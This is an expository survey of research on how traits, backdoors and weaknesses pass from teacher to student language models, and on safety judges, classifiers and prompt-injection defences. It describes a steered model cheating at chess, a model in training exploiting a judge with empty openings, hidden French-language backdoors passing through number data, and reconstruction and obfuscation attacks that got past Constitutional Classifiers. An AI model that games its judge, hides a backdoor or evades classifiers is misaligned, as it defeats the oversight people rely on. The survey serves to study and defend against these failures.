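*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models,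 and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, but not when teacher and student came from different base models.

A gradient argument explains why the base model matters. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

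$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Whatever the input is about, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, the student's step moves it towards the trait too, or at worst leaves the trait unchanged.

A toy model has two weights, both starting at zero. Its preference for cats is $w_1+w_2$, and its answer to a question about numbers is $3w_1-w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves its weights to (1, 1), which changes its answer about numbers to 2. A student that starts from (0, 0) and takes a step of size 0.1 towards that answer moves to (0.6, −0.2), and its preference for cats rises from 0 to 0.4. If a different model's preference for cats were $w_2-w_1$, the same step would lower it by 0.8. Training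 on the teacher's answers about numbers therefore passes on the trait only when the student's weights are arranged like the teacher's.

The argument covers one small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas in the standard experiment only its instructions did. Work by Blank and colleagues helps to close this gap. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), they found that such an instruction has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.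 Hiding those positions during training removed most of the effect.

### Backdoors, skills and hacking

A liking for owls is a simple trait that a prompt can produce just as well. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way, using Qwen models for both.

Their backdoor experiment comes closest to the case of a fragile teacher, because the unwanted behaviour does not appear on ordinary inputs. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with the trigger. They then wrote number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. After training on about 90,000 of these sequences, three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0%,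 16.8% and 38.8% individually) and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. The average was 20.2% for female names that the teachers had not trained on, so the students had learned something more general than a list of names.

For the hacking experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a chess game in which the model can beat a much stronger program only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. They steered a teacher until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then trained three students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students hacked in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the base model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers hacked in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers did not by itself cause cheating. Each student played only 64 episodes, but all three hacked in at least 50.0% of them, far more than the controls.

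In two further experiments, the teachers learned skills. One learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which the base model could not do at all. The other became better at counting letters in lists of words. The researchers took the teachers' replies to unrelated requests, removed those with words connected to the task, and trained the students on the rest.

In some of these experiments, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities are the text equivalent of soft labels and carry more information about the teacher than the text it writes. The table shows where the probabilities made a difference. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outputs that the student's predictions explain.

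| Behaviour | Student trained on token probabilities | Student trained on the written text only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network | $R^2$ of 0.38 | $R^2$ of 0.00 |
| Counting letters | not reported | accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% |
| French after a female name | 23.5% with 90,000 sequences | 17.0% at its peak and 8.5% at the end, with 4.5 million sequences |
| Hacking at chess | 58.3% | not reported |

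Only the random-network skill clearly needed the probabilities, and that result was the best of three. With the other two random networks, the students' $R^2$ was 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below that of a simple linear formula. The backdoor passed through text alone, but it took 50 times as much data and the researchers had made that teacher differently, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

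The set-up favoured transfer in other ways. For the main backdoor result, Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and trained only the attention layers, which relate one token to another. When they trained the other layers as well, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. They present their results as proof that such transfer can happen and make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training.

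### More data and less predictable traits

A larger dataset can make a hidden trait clearer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher one of 16 favourite animals and trained students on 1,000 to 40,000 number sequences generated by the teachers. With 1,000 sequences, the student's preference for its teacher's animal rose more than its preference for any other in only 2 of the 16 cases, and a teacher that favoured tigers might produce a student that favoured lions. With 40,000 sequences, the teacher's animal gained the most in 14 cases. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect, so the number of different sequences mattered, not just the amount of training. Testing a small sample of a dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears when a developer trains on all of it.

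Dong and colleagues also instructed a teacher to be evil. Students trained on 40,000 of its filtered outputs gave unsafe answers to 33.7% of test questions, compared with 2.0% for students of an ordinary teacher. Human judges found similar rates, 38.0% and 3.3%.

The trait that appears in the student may differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers, across many teachers and several kinds of data. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more probability than the one the teacher favoured. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

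Amjith and colleagues found that students trained only on numbers often learn the subject of a teacher's preference but not the preference itself. Students of a teacher that hated cats named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. When an image generator used one of the cat students to interpret prompts that left the animal open, it drew cats more often, by 8.9 percentage points for one such prompt. Favourite colours and artistic styles had almost no effect on the pictures. The changes in the generator's output were modest, and nobody then trained a classifier on the images.

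### When hidden transfer fails

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends heavily on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and the rank $r$ sets how many trainable numbers the addition has. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

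In experiments by Nief and colleagues, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. When the teacher preferred wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The rank with the strongest transfer differed by animal, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The researchers suggest that at some ranks the student can match the teacher's numbers only by also changing in some other way.

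The wording around the test question mattered just as much. Qwen models normally begin each conversation with a short text that gives their name. The students had trained with this text, and when Nief and colleagues left it out of the test, the wolf student's rate at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. When they switched off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared in the cat and eagle students they tested this way.

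Calling the transfer an artifact may still be too strong. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, and Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Some failures to find transfer may also depend on how it is measured. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1 when they counted the animals that students named, but Zhao and Zhong found patterns of related traits in the same model family by tracking small changes in probability. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened transfer by a factor of 1.3 in a Llama model and 1.9 in a Gemma model.

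Sharing a base model still makes a large difference to transfer, though it looks less strictly necessary than it first seemed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists it as a condition of the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, which has a different base, on the letter-counting teacher's replies. It then scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% before training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Dong and colleagues found some transfer between model families, but it was noisier and became visible only after they subtracted the effect of training on an ordinary teacher's data.

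Backdoors that were not designed to survive distillation seldom do. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took Llama 2 models with six standard backdoors, each designed to make the model answer harmful requests when it sees a trigger. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 model, using the teacher's token probabilities on an ordinary set of instructions. The triggers worked on the teachers in 10.3% to 93.3% of tests, but on the students in no more than 5.7%. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger did not make students more likely to comply.

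The triggers almost never appeared in the instructions, so the teachers' answers gave the students very little information about them. Token probabilities and a closely related student were therefore not enough to transfer these backdoors, although the French backdoor transferred through data with no triggers. The selected data and the restriction to attention layers may explain much of the difference.

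De Muri and colleagues warn that these failures should not reassure developers, because the six backdoors were not designed to survive distillation. Backdoors that they designed to survive it worked on students in up to about 60% of tests. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, had already warned that backdoors could pass to students when developers distil on synthetic inputs because they lack the original training data. Later work such as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for ways to detect or prevent hidden transfer more generally.

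### Fragility as a hidden trait

No published study appears to have tested whether adversarial fragility can pass subliminally. Dubiński and colleagues list the traits that earlier experiments had transferred, including favourite animals, answering in a particular language, flattery and malicious personas. The list does not include vulnerability to attack, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test it either.

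The available results are relevant but don't answer the question. Dong and colleagues' students gave unsafe answers to plain questions, whereas a fragile model gives safe answers until someone attacks it. The French backdoor stays hidden until a particular input appears, but the researchers had trained it into the teacher as a single clear rule. Accidental fragility consists of many small errors, which may affect a teacher's outputs more weakly or less consistently. Angell and colleagues studied real jailbreaks, but they measured transfer in the other direction, and their teachers wrote meaningful text.

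The gradient argument applies to any property that a small training step can change, so it gives some reason to expect an effect. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of one base model, one with adversarial training and one without, and having both write number sequences. They would then train a fresh copy of the base model on each set and attack both students in the same way. Both students would already have the base model's weaknesses, so only a difference between them would show that anything had passed through the numbers. The difference might also mean that the adversarially trained teacher had passed on some of its robustness.

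## Generators, response writers and judges in language-model training

Adversarial training for a language model can involve several teacher models. A generator produces attacks, a judge labels which ones worked, and a response writer supplies the answers the target model should have given.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a working loop of this kind for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. For each training example, an attacker model writes candidate injections, the target responds to them, and a judge model scores the responses. The attacker model uses the scores to write better candidates. The researchers pair the strongest of 240 candidates with an answer that ignores the injection, add the pair to the training data, and then update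 the target's weights. Because the target has changed, the search for attacks starts again.

An error at any step changes the data in its own way:

| Step | Possible error | What it puts into the data |
|---|---|---|
| The generator proposes attacks | It never tries some kinds of attack | No examples of those attacks |
| The target responds | It happens to give a safe reply to an attack that often works | A dangerous attack recorded as harmless |
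| The judge marks failures | It accepts a harmful reply | No correction for a real failure |
| The judge marks failures | It rejects an acceptable reply | A correction where none was needed |
| The writer supplies the desired answer | The answer is wrong, evasive or harmful | A bad answer presented as the right one |
| Training updates the target | The target learns a shortcut that fits the examples | Nothing yet, but later attacks target a model with a new weakness |

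Language models generate text partly at random, so one reply is weak evidence of how well an attack works. If an attack works one time in ten, sampling a single reply will miss it 90% of the time, and sampling ten will still miss it about 35% of the time.

The judge's errors also affect the generator. In a loop like the one above, the attacker model drops candidates that score badly, including successful attacks the judge failed to recognise. The search then moves away from the attacks the judge can't detect.

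### Attacks that the generator never tries

If a generator can't produce some kinds of attack, the training data will lack examples of them, and perfect labels on the other examples can't fill that gap. The gap is also hard to notice when a developer tests the target with the same generator, because the attacks it can produce will have stopped working and the test will leave out the ones it can't.

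An experiment on images shows how misleading such a test can be. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adversarially trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. The training attack took a single step, changing every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raised the loss. They then tested the trained networks with a direct attack, which used the network's own gradients, and a transferred attack, which used the gradients of a substitute network trained to imitate its answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with pixel brightness measured from 0 to 1.

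| Change per pixel in training | Change per pixel in the attack | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

A direct attack has more information than one made through a substitute network, so it should normally do better. Against the network trained with small changes it did much worse, which is a sign of gradient masking. Training had flattened the loss close to each image, so the network's own gradients no longer led to its mistakes. The substitute's gradients did lead to those mistakes, which remained a little further from each image.

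The research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023) draws on this result in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* to warn more generally that a model trained against a helper that attacks it may come to look good to the helper without becoming any more robust. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the first network faced attacks at least twice as large as any in its training, which makes some of its failures unsurprising. Training with changes of 0.3 nearly stopped both attacks of that size, so a stronger generator solved most of the problem.

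Papernot and colleagues also tried a hosted Google service. It could not generate new attacks at every training step, so they added large batches of adversarial examples at intervals. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary test images and 100% of the transferred attacks.

Many generators for language models search through text without using gradients, so gradient masking in the strict sense may not occur. But a target model can learn to recognise the phrasing that one generator tends to use, and that generator's success rate then falls to zero while other phrasings still work. As with images, testers can address this by attacking the model with a method that was not used in its training.

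### The two errors of a judge

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 attempts and 5% of them produce a harmful reply. The judge misses 10% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones.

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge accepts the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Acceptable reply | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The judge classifies 94.75% of replies correctly, yet more than half of the replies it flags for correction are acceptable. That share grows as training makes harmful replies rarer. If only 1% of attempts produce harmful replies, the judge flags 495 acceptable replies for every 90 harmful ones.

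Training does not correct the 50 missed failures, so those attacks keep working. Some pipelines may also reuse accepted replies as examples of good behaviour, which would train the target directly on the 50 harmful replies.

The harm from a false alarm depends on which reply the judge flags. Many of the 9,025 correctly accepted replies would be refusals of attacks. If the judge had flagged one of these, the writer would have supplied another refusal and little would have changed. But a generator also produces questions that only sound dangerous, such as which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. If the judge flags a helpful answer to that question, the writer may replace it with a refusal, and the target learns to refuse people who need the answer.

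Clustered errors do more harm than scattered ones, as with wrong image labels. If all 50 misses came from one kind of reply that the judge can't assess, the target would get no training on that kind, and further rounds with the same judge would not help.

### How often judges fail

Measurements suggest that judges' errors do cluster. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. Another model then rewrote the replies in different styles. New human labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones, so the rewriting had not changed which replies were harmful. In a separate test, the researchers added harmless text before and after each original reply. Each cell below gives the share of harmful replies missed, then the share of safe replies flagged.

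| Judge | Original replies | Rewritten as stories | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% / 22% | 36% / 14% | 12% / 16% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 70% / 4% | 90% / 2% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 18% | 28% / 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% | 100% / 0% |

WildGuard fits the description of a fragile teacher because it was the best judge of the original replies but failed once Eiras and colleagues added harmless text. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since on the stories WildGuard's fell only from 93% to 91% while its misses rose from 1 in 50 to 6 in 50. HarmBench did better when the added text was short, but its misses rose from 12% to 94% as the text got longer.

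These rates are rough because they come from only 50 replies of each kind. If they held for the 10,000 attempts above, WildGuard would miss 10 of the 500 harmful replies and flag 1,140 acceptable ones when judging the replies in their original form, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. With the added text, it would flag nothing, and a developer might conclude that the target had become perfectly safe.

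Judges that check answers for correctness have a similar weakness. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. They tested ten responses that contained only a blank, a punctuation mark or a few words that normally introduce a solution. They call an accepted response a false positive, but for training it is a failure that the judge missed. The table shows how often judges accepted these responses across five sets of questions. The last column shows how well each judge agreed with human judges on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

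| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

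A judge model's agreement with people hardly predicts whether it will reject empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with human judges about as well as GPT-4o does but accepts more than four times as many empty responses. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked better, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of mathematics problems. On a set of general questions, where many answers can't be judged without the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

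Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when it ruined one of their training runs. They were using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model in training stopped solving problems and produced openings of fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge kept rewarding even though nobody had designed them as an attack. FAR.AI had warned in 2023 that this arrangement is especially risky, because a model trained on a judge's rewards is directly rewarded for exploiting the judge's errors.

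Labels from the same judge also produced a student far more robust than the judge itself. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had marked as correct or incorrect. It accepts only 1.1% of empty responses, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts differed somewhat between judges, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The likely reason, as in robust self-training, is that the teacher labeled ordinary attempts at answers, where it is reliable, and few of the inputs that fool it.

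To make Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and marked incorrect. None matched any of the ten test responses. Adding them nearly eliminated the remaining errors without much reducing the judge's agreement with people, so the gap in coverage was easy to fill once someone knew about it.

A judge can also err by applying its own idea of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they can learn from new information but seldom change a verdict when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicts with their prior assumptions. If a developer writes a new safety policy into the judge's prompt, the resulting training data may therefore still follow the old one.

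### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains judges on the policy instead of only describing it to them. Its Constitutional Classifiers monitor chatbot conversations and block harmful content, so their errors can either let jailbreaks through or block ordinary users.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic data. They generated the data from a written constitution that defines which categories of content are harmful and which are permissible. When a new threat appears, developers can change the constitution and generate more data. The researchers also used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing examples, and added large pools of harmless inputs and outputs to limit false alarms. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the chatbot's output as it appeared.

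This first system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then found two ways around it. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text such as a computer program, and had the chatbot reassemble them. Obfuscation attacks made the chatbot answer in a code or metaphor that looked innocent to a classifier without access to the prompt.

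Some of these attacks also make the chatbot less capable. In tests on difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the prompt. It needed no new kind of training data, because the existing prompt classifier already performed well when given the whole exchange. Part of the old weakness therefore came from the judge's limited input rather than from its training by teacher models. The new arrangement also checked outputs with a larger model, so the extra context may not account for all of the improvement.

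Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by having people try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. The two-stage system screens every exchange with a small classifier and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one.

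| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older design's, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally weak, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable about one time in four. The exchange classifier also seems to take longer to break. Four attacks on the older design obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

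Language models judged the answers in these tests, so the vulnerability counts also depend on the judges. A judge that missed a harmful answer would make a system look safer than it is, and answers in code could be the hardest to judge.

The final system adds a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a classification at every token. Copying the label to each token would have marked the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmful and trained the probe to raise false alarms. The researchers instead averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens and gave more weight in training to the tokens that mattered most for the classification.

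This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, about an eighth of the earlier refusal rate. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The two-stage system without the probe had passed the same test in the organised trials. But experts outside those trials used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for it, meaning strategies that work on most questions in a domain. The final system's better result may therefore partly reflect who was attacking it.

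### Meta SecAlign and its undefended teacher

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to ignore prompt injections, using answers written by a model that usually obeys them. It starts with an ordinary collection of instructions, some of which come with data to work on. To make a training example, it inserts one instruction into the data of another. For example, a user might ask for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data might read "omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga.

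The undefended model then writes the desired answer from the recipe request alone and the undesired answer from the inserted yoga question alone. Training makes the target model prefer the desired answer when it receives the request and the question together. The undefended model never has to resist an injection while writing, so its weakness can't directly affect the answers. The target starts as a copy of that model and already has all its weaknesses, so hidden transfer through harmless text is not a concern either.

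The published procedure doesn't check or filter these answers, so if the undefended model gets the recipe wrong, the wrong recipe becomes the target. The researchers accept that the method can't improve a model on tasks it already fails.

Researchers compared three response writers for Llama 3.3 70B. An attack's success rate is the share of injections that the model obeys. SEP tests how models follow instructions, and AgentDojo tests agents that use tools such as email and banking software.

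| Writer of the training answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| The undefended model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| text-davinci-003, an older model | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5 is a much more capable writer than Llama, but its answers produced a far less robust student. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues attribute this to style, because the target has to learn to write like GPT-5 as well as to ignore injections, and learning the style interferes with learning to ignore injections. The 0% for the older writer is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because an agent that completes so few tasks would also complete few for an attacker.

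The first version of the method, *SecAlign* (2024), always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request, and sometimes returned nothing. Moving about half the insertions to the beginning raised AgentDojo completion from 15.5% to 84.5%. The undefended model wrote the answers in both cases, so the gain came from the position of the insertions. Training only on insertions at the end had caused needless refusals, as a judge's false alarms would be expected to do.

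Fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign's 70B model on every test that used fixed attacks. The model did worse against attackers who adapt. On another instruction-following test, a gradient-based attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. The researchers say that prompt injection remains unsolved.

Later attacks widened the gap. *Learning to Inject* (2026) confirms that fixed templates almost never work on the 70B model, and notes that no fixed training set covers attacks learned through reinforcement learning. On the smaller 8B model, *PISmith* (2026) measured average success rates of 11% to 21% for three attacks that search through text. An earlier learned attack, RL-Hammer, reached 48% on its first attempt and 70% within ten, and PISmith's own attack did better. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms on three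 unrelated models, without targeting prompt injection. The best algorithm succeeded every time on the 70B model, compared with 82% for the strongest existing method.

### A fragile reference model

Narrow training attacks are one cause of these failures. Chen, Peng and colleagues identify another in the training objective, where the undefended model has a second job. Meta SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one example is

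$$L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the input with the injection, $y_w$ the desired answer and $y_l$ the undesired one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the target model during training, $\pi_0$ gives those of the undefended model, and $\beta$ is a constant. $\sigma$ again turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The loss compares the two models so that training doesn't change the target model more than necessary. But $\pi_0$ also receives the injected input, on which it usually prefers $y_l$, so the loss measures the target model's progress from a very low starting point.

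Their SecPO loss changes only the undefended model's input, replacing $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')$ with $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$, where $x$ is $x'$ without the injection. An ideal defended model would respond to $x'$ exactly as the undefended model responds to $x$, so the loss uses the right target even though no ideal model exists.

For a single example, both losses push the weights in the same direction but with different strengths, given by $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta=0.1$ and the undefended model's log-probability for the right answer is 20 higher than for the wrong one on the clean input and 20 lower on the injected input.

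| Target's preference for the right answer under attack | Strength with DPO | Strength with SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the target is still as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one, but DPO has already lost three quarters of its initial strength, while SecPO continues to lower the probability of the wrong answer. In a training run on an 8B Llama model, DPO lowered the log-probability of undesired answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

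In adversarial distillation on images, researchers also choose whether to show the teacher the original input or the attacked one. Wrong labels on attacked images did little harm in that setting, but the teachers were mostly robust. The undefended language model follows nearly every injection in some tests, so its behaviour on attacked inputs is a much worse guide for training.

The 2024 paper had suggested generating fresh, optimised injections during training, and the *SecPO* work did this with the search loop described at the start. Compared with Meta SecAlign, adversarial training lowered the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. The new loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta SecAlign and 8.8% against the new model. Using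 fixed attacks on the same benchmark, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues had reported success rates of about 2% against their defended models, which shows how much the measured rate can depend on the generator used for testing.

These results come from Chen, Peng and colleagues, who built the defence. They also assume that attackers can't read the model's weights, although they report some added resistance to attackers who can. They have released the weights, so anyone can now test the model against attacks that use them.

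## How errors grow or shrink along a chain of models

Most of the experiments so far stopped after one teacher and one student. But a student can teach the next model, and over many rounds a small difference in how much weakness each student inherits grows large.

A simple formula shows this. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real models. Take a fixed collection of attacks and let $e_t$ be the share of them that fool model number $t$ in the chain. Then

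$$e_{t+1} = r\,e_t + n$$

where $r$ is the part of the teacher's exploitable share that the student still has after any repair, and $n$ is the part that the student's own training newly introduces. If $r$ is below 1, the share settles at $n/(1-r)$. The table uses $n = 2\%$.

| Inherited part $r$ | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 17% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4% |
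| 0.95 | 30% | 30.5% | 32.3% | 34.0% | 39.2% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 2% | 9.0% | 16.1% | 36.9% | 40% |

With $r = 0.5$, most of the damage disappears within five rounds. With $r = 0.95$, each student loses one in twenty of its teacher's weaknesses, which is too few to offset the new ones. To break even at 30%, it would have to lose one in fifteen. The last row starts with a teacher that resists every attack and still approaches 40%, so a robust first teacher only delays the problem.

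Results from earlier sections suggest that $r$ varies widely. Measuring a single step can't separate $r$ from $n$, but it gives an upper limit on $r$ because $n$ can't be negative. The judge trained on Qwen2.5-72B's labels accepted about a sixtieth as many empty responses as its teacher, so $r$ was at most about 0.02. For the French backdoor that passed through number sequences, $r$ was at most about 0.25.

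The formula assumes that $r$ and $n$ are constant and independent, but a repair can itself create a weakness, as when the first SecAlign models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. It also assumes that each student has one teacher, while real training sets often mix the outputs of several. Finally, it counts attacks without measuring how easy they are to find. An attacker needs only one that works, so a 4% share may be little safer than a 40% share.

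### One bad answer among many copies

The formula also treats each teacher as a single model. In some proposals, the teacher is a group of copies working together, and a failure in one copy can spread to the rest before any student trains on their output.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method of this kind for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In the version now known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a model splits a hard question into easier ones, sends those to copies of itself and combines the answers. This step is called amplification because the group can answer questions that one copy can't. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the group's answer directly. Copies of the new model then form the next group.

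FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares IDA with other ways of using one model to train another. Unlike a model trained on a judge's rewards, the copies in IDA have little incentive to exploit their helpers, since each does better by avoiding questions that would make the others fail. But a model may have unusually good information about its own weak points, which would make it highly able to exploit its copies. If one part of the tree of questions turns adversarial, its answer could "infect" the rest. FAR.AI rates the overall risk as medium, compared with high for training on a learned reward, and calls these ratings subjective.

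A worst-case calculation shows how fast errors could grow. Suppose each copy fails on 1% of questions, independently of the others, and a hard question needs ten sub-answers. If any one failure spoils the final answer, the group fails with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If the next model inherits that failure rate and the process repeats, the rate rises to 63%, and after another round to almost 100%.

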